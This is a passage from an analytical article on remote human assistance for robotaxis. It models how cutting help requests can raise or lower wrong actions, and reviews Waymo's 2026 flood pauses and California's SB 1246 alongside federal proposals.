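Waymo's first reason is partly persuasive, because its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed. But a company that sells driverless rides also benefits if customers and investors believe that its cars need little help. In its report on the seven companies, Senator Markey's office says the public may be right to doubt whether Tesla's taxis are truly autonomous. A company might withhold its figures to protect trade secrets or to hide weaknesses. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, which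 would address the concern about competitors.

### The case for asking rarely

Fewer requests mean lower staff costs, but the saving shrinks as a fleet matures. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, a company with five vehicles per assistant spends $6 per vehicle per hour. At Waymo's February ratio of about 43 vehicles per assistant, the cost is about 70 cents. A new company therefore has a strong financial reason to reduce requests, while Waymo would save only those 70 cents even if it eliminated them.

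A vehicle that rarely needs help is also less affected by failed connections. If 3,000 cars each make two requests an hour and the connection is down 0.5% of the time, about 30 requests an hour go unanswered. If each car makes only one request every 50 hours, about one request goes unanswered every three hours across the fleet.

This calculation assumes that connections fail independently of the need for help, but a storm or power failure can both cut connections and create the need for help. A low request rate on ordinary days is weak evidence of how often cars will ask during such an event, because a car that rarely asks for help may still ask at every dark traffic signal. Engineers would have to simulate a blackout with the connection switched off to find out how many cars would block a junction.

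Each request also gives a person a chance to answer wrongly. Removing requests therefore prevents some human errors, but the software then has to make those decisions itself and may make more errors than the assistants did.

### What a count of requests leaves out

A simple model shows when fewer requests make a fleet safer. Over a million miles, the expected number of wrong actions is approximately

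*W* = *u* + *nq*(1 − *r*) + *nlf*

Here *u* is the number of wrong actions the cars take without asking, and *n* is the number of requests. Assistants answer a share *q* of requests wrongly, and the cars reject a share *r* of those wrong answers. A share *l* of requests gets no answer, and *f* is the chance that the car's fallback then goes wrong.

Suppose the cars make 10,000 requests, assistants are wrong 0.2% of the time, and the cars reject half of the wrong answers. One request in 100 gets no answer, and the fallback goes wrong in 1% of those cases. The cars also take two wrong actions without asking. The developer then cuts requests to 1,000, so the cars make the other 9,000 decisions alone. The table compares software that gets 1% of those decisions wrong with software that gets 0.05% wrong.

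| Software | Requests | Wrong without asking | Wrong after an answer | Wrong after no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Asks less, guesses more | 1,000 | 92 | 1 | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| Asks less, decides better | 1,000 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 7.6 |

Both new versions make 90% fewer requests than the original, but one takes seven times as many wrong actions and the other takes 40% fewer. With these figures, moving a decision from the assistants to the software is worthwhile only if the software gets it wrong less than 0.11% of the time. It is impossible to tell which version a company has built from the number of requests alone.

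A target for keeping requests low can push developers towards the worse version. In the earlier example, an error carried a penalty of 1,000, and the car asked for help when its chance of being wrong was above 0.3%. If a developer adds a penalty of 50 for each request during training to meet the target, that threshold rises to 5.3%. The car would then act alone with a 1-in-20 chance of being wrong, even when an assistant was free to answer.

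None of the companies told Markey that it trains its software this way. But in its letter, Waymo presents a falling rate of requests as evidence of improvement, and says it expects the rate to keep falling and will change staffing accordingly. If Waymo cuts staff before its software improves, longer queues will pressure engineers to make the cars request help less often.

The remedy is to count wrong actions taken without asking, as well as requests for help. Reviewers can look for these errors in a sample of decisions after the drive, checking some kinds of decision more often than others. Suppose a fleet made 100,000 decisions without asking. Reviewers check the 1,000 the software was least sure about and a random 1% of the rest. They find three errors in the first group and two in the second.

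Each error in the random sample represents about 100 errors, so the estimated total is 203, almost all of them in decisions the software was confident about. Because that sample contained only two errors, the true total could plausibly be from about 30 to more than 700. A company would need a much larger sample to tell whether a software update had increased or reduced the number of errors.

A company can find some errors with less work by comparing its cars' routes with outside records of road closures, flooded streets and traffic citations. For each car that went somewhere it should not have gone, the company can then check whether the car had asked for help. This method finds only mistakes that someone else recorded, but it doesn't rely on the software's own estimate of what was difficult.

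### Assistants who seldom act

If requests become rare, assistants may also lose skills they no longer use. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 290 people at 40 hours each. If the fleet needs help at flooded streets 100 times a week, each assistant handles one such request about every three weeks. If better software reduces this to five times a week, each assistant handles one about every 58 weeks.

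By then the software probably handles the easy cases itself, and remote assistants see only the ones it can't. Their error rate may therefore rise even if the total number of errors falls. In the model above, a higher *q* would offset part of the benefit of a lower *n*.

A company can give rare requests to a small group instead of spreading them over the whole staff. If 30 specialists handle five requests about flooded streets a week, each gets one about every six weeks. Waymo already sends its most complex cases to its Event Response Team. But a small team has less spare capacity when a storm produces 50 such requests in an hour.

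Simulator practice is the other obvious remedy. Waymo requires recertification every six months, about twice as often as a flooded street comes up in the example. Zoox says in its letter that it provides extra training when it changes its tools or expands its service area.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly these skills fade. The vessel experiment by Veitch and colleagues was too short to show it, and the companies have not published any figures. The companies could measure the loss by testing assistants just before each refresher course as well as after it, since the score beforehand would help show how much the assistants had forgotten.

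### Staying off the road

A company can also keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly, so that it needs neither better software nor more assistants for those conditions. Waymo's problems with flooding in 2026 show the drawbacks of this approach.

In May, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo paused its service and recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). It also tightened the weather limits on its cars. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that after a software update, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and Waymo paused service there too. The pauses that month affected Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

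Heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November. The city centre received 58.7 millimetres, almost its usual total for the month, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had watched the storm approach for hours and reduced the number of cars in service. At about 11 a.m. it suspended service throughout the Bay Area, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) also reported. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars got stuck in flooded streets.

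One passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that her Waymo stopped at a flooded junction while other drivers honked. The company's staff got it into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. Infobae writes that they manoeuvred it remotely, but they may only have suggested a path, since Waymo says it does not drive its cars remotely.

In Texas the dangerous error was driving into water, while in San Francisco cars caused trouble by stopping at it. The tighter limits after May may have contributed to this change, but the reports do not establish that. If the car in San Antonio never requested help, it would have improved Waymo's figures for help requests, while the San Francisco car that needed half an hour of attention would have made them worse.

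Waymo resumed service the next day, then paused it again at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before storms that the city expected to cause coastal flooding. The company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews and would restore service gradually as the weather improved, but it gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The mayor's office had discussed the forecast with Waymo for several days.

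Waymo has not published how many trips it lost, but its figures from last winter allow a rough estimate. It gave 400,000 rides a week, or 57,000 a day, with about 3,000 cars. If each car carried an equal share, the roughly 800 cars in the Bay Area gave about 15,000 rides a day. Pausing service there would mean losing about 15,000 trips in a day or 107,000 in a week. The losses would probably be higher now that the fleet has grown.

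Waymo gives up more trips per flood if it also pauses for storms that turn out to be harmless. If only one forecast in three leads to serious flooding, it gives up 45,000 trips for each flood its cars avoid. If a reduced fleet would have had five cars stuck, that is 9,000 trips for each stuck car avoided. This seems too many to spare other drivers a short delay, but it may be reasonable if one of the five cars would have blocked an ambulance.

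Pausing could also make some of the 15,000 trips more dangerous if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. This assumes that Waymo's comparison of crash rates is right and also holds in heavy rain. The risk is smaller when people cancel their trips, as the mayor asked them to do before the November storms.

The company could instead close only the streets likely to flood. This would preserve most trips, but it would need to predict which drains would overflow. Sudden power failures and earthquakes cannot be forecast, so a fleet that withdraws from storms still needs a plan for conditions that arise while its cars are on the road.

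Withdrawing vehicles from service can also make published figures misleading. A company that parks its cars whenever it rains heavily will report fewer requests for help and fewer wrong actions per mile without having improved its software. A fair comparison between companies should therefore include the hours of service each one cancelled.

Some lawmakers want to make such limits compulsory. In December 2025, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act, which Markey's office says would restrict driving systems to conditions in which they are safe. The hard part would be deciding how much evidence of safety a company needs for each condition, especially for a flood that happens once in several years.

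### Rules in California and Congress

California has gone furthest towards regulating remote staff in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Congress is considering several proposals.

| Subject | California's SB 1246 | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California | Markey's planned bill would set standards for assistants' location and qualifications |
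| Connection | Companies need enough capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions | Markey's planned bill would set standards for latency |
| Emergencies | The DMV must issue guidelines by 1 July 2028 on how quickly local technicians should arrive | A House bill would set national standards to keep vehicles from impeding emergency work |
| Reporting | Companies must report stuck vehicles, obstructions, crashes and technicians' response times every quarter | The AV Safety Data Act would require figures on mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries |

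California's rule on location and licences applies to remote drivers. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed in July, also set requirements for remote assistants. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on both groups even though their tasks are very different. It also argued that the state should set performance requirements and let companies decide how to meet them.

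The change makes the distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants more important. Tesla's staff who take direct control would presumably count as remote drivers. Waymo could keep its assistants in the Philippines as long as the state accepts that they do not drive, a claim Koopman disputes.

The capacity rule addresses one cause of stalled cars. But a connection that can carry hundreds of sessions is of little use if only 70 people are available to answer, so the rule alone does not provide the backup operations Missy Cummings called for after the San Francisco blackout.

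The law relies on people nearby to deal with cars that remote staff cannot move. Companies must send a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from the emergency services. If a failure affects a whole fleet, they must also tell local authorities where the cars are. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that a human must be there to respond when something goes wrong.

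In California, commercial vehicles without manual controls must also let remote staff put them in neutral, move them as an emergency official directs, or switch them off, so a company there could not do without remote people completely.

Cities can sue companies for some violations. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that penalties apply when a vehicle blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. The penalties give companies a reason to pay for nearby crews, and perhaps to adopt limited remote driving like Tesla's. But half an hour is a long time to hold up an ambulance, so a company could avoid a fine and still respond too slowly.

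The law will produce useful figures on stuck cars and slow responses, but the official summary of what companies must report does not mention how often cars ask for help, how often assistants answer wrongly or how often cars act wrongly without asking. The state could therefore learn which fleets block roads most, but not whether a fall in requests came from better software or from cars guessing more often.

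The federal proposals are at earlier stages. Senator Markey's office announced the AV Safety Data Act in the Senate on 29 January 2026, six months after Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in the House. Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). On 31 March, Markey promised his bill on remote assistance and asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. He does not appear to have introduced the bill by late November.

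The US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September. The strategy imposes no binding duties, but it announces an early step towards rules on how well automated driving systems must perform, The Legal 500 reports. Such rules could test the car and its remote assistants together, as Koopman proposes, if they measured results on the road. The new UN regulations contain a similar requirement of "no unreasonable risk".

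Early in 2026, Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state restrictions on automated vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. It would create a national safety database and bar state and local transport agencies from requiring crash reports that the database already covers. If Congress passed this draft, California might lose parts of SB 1246 before they take effect, including some of its crash-reporting requirements.
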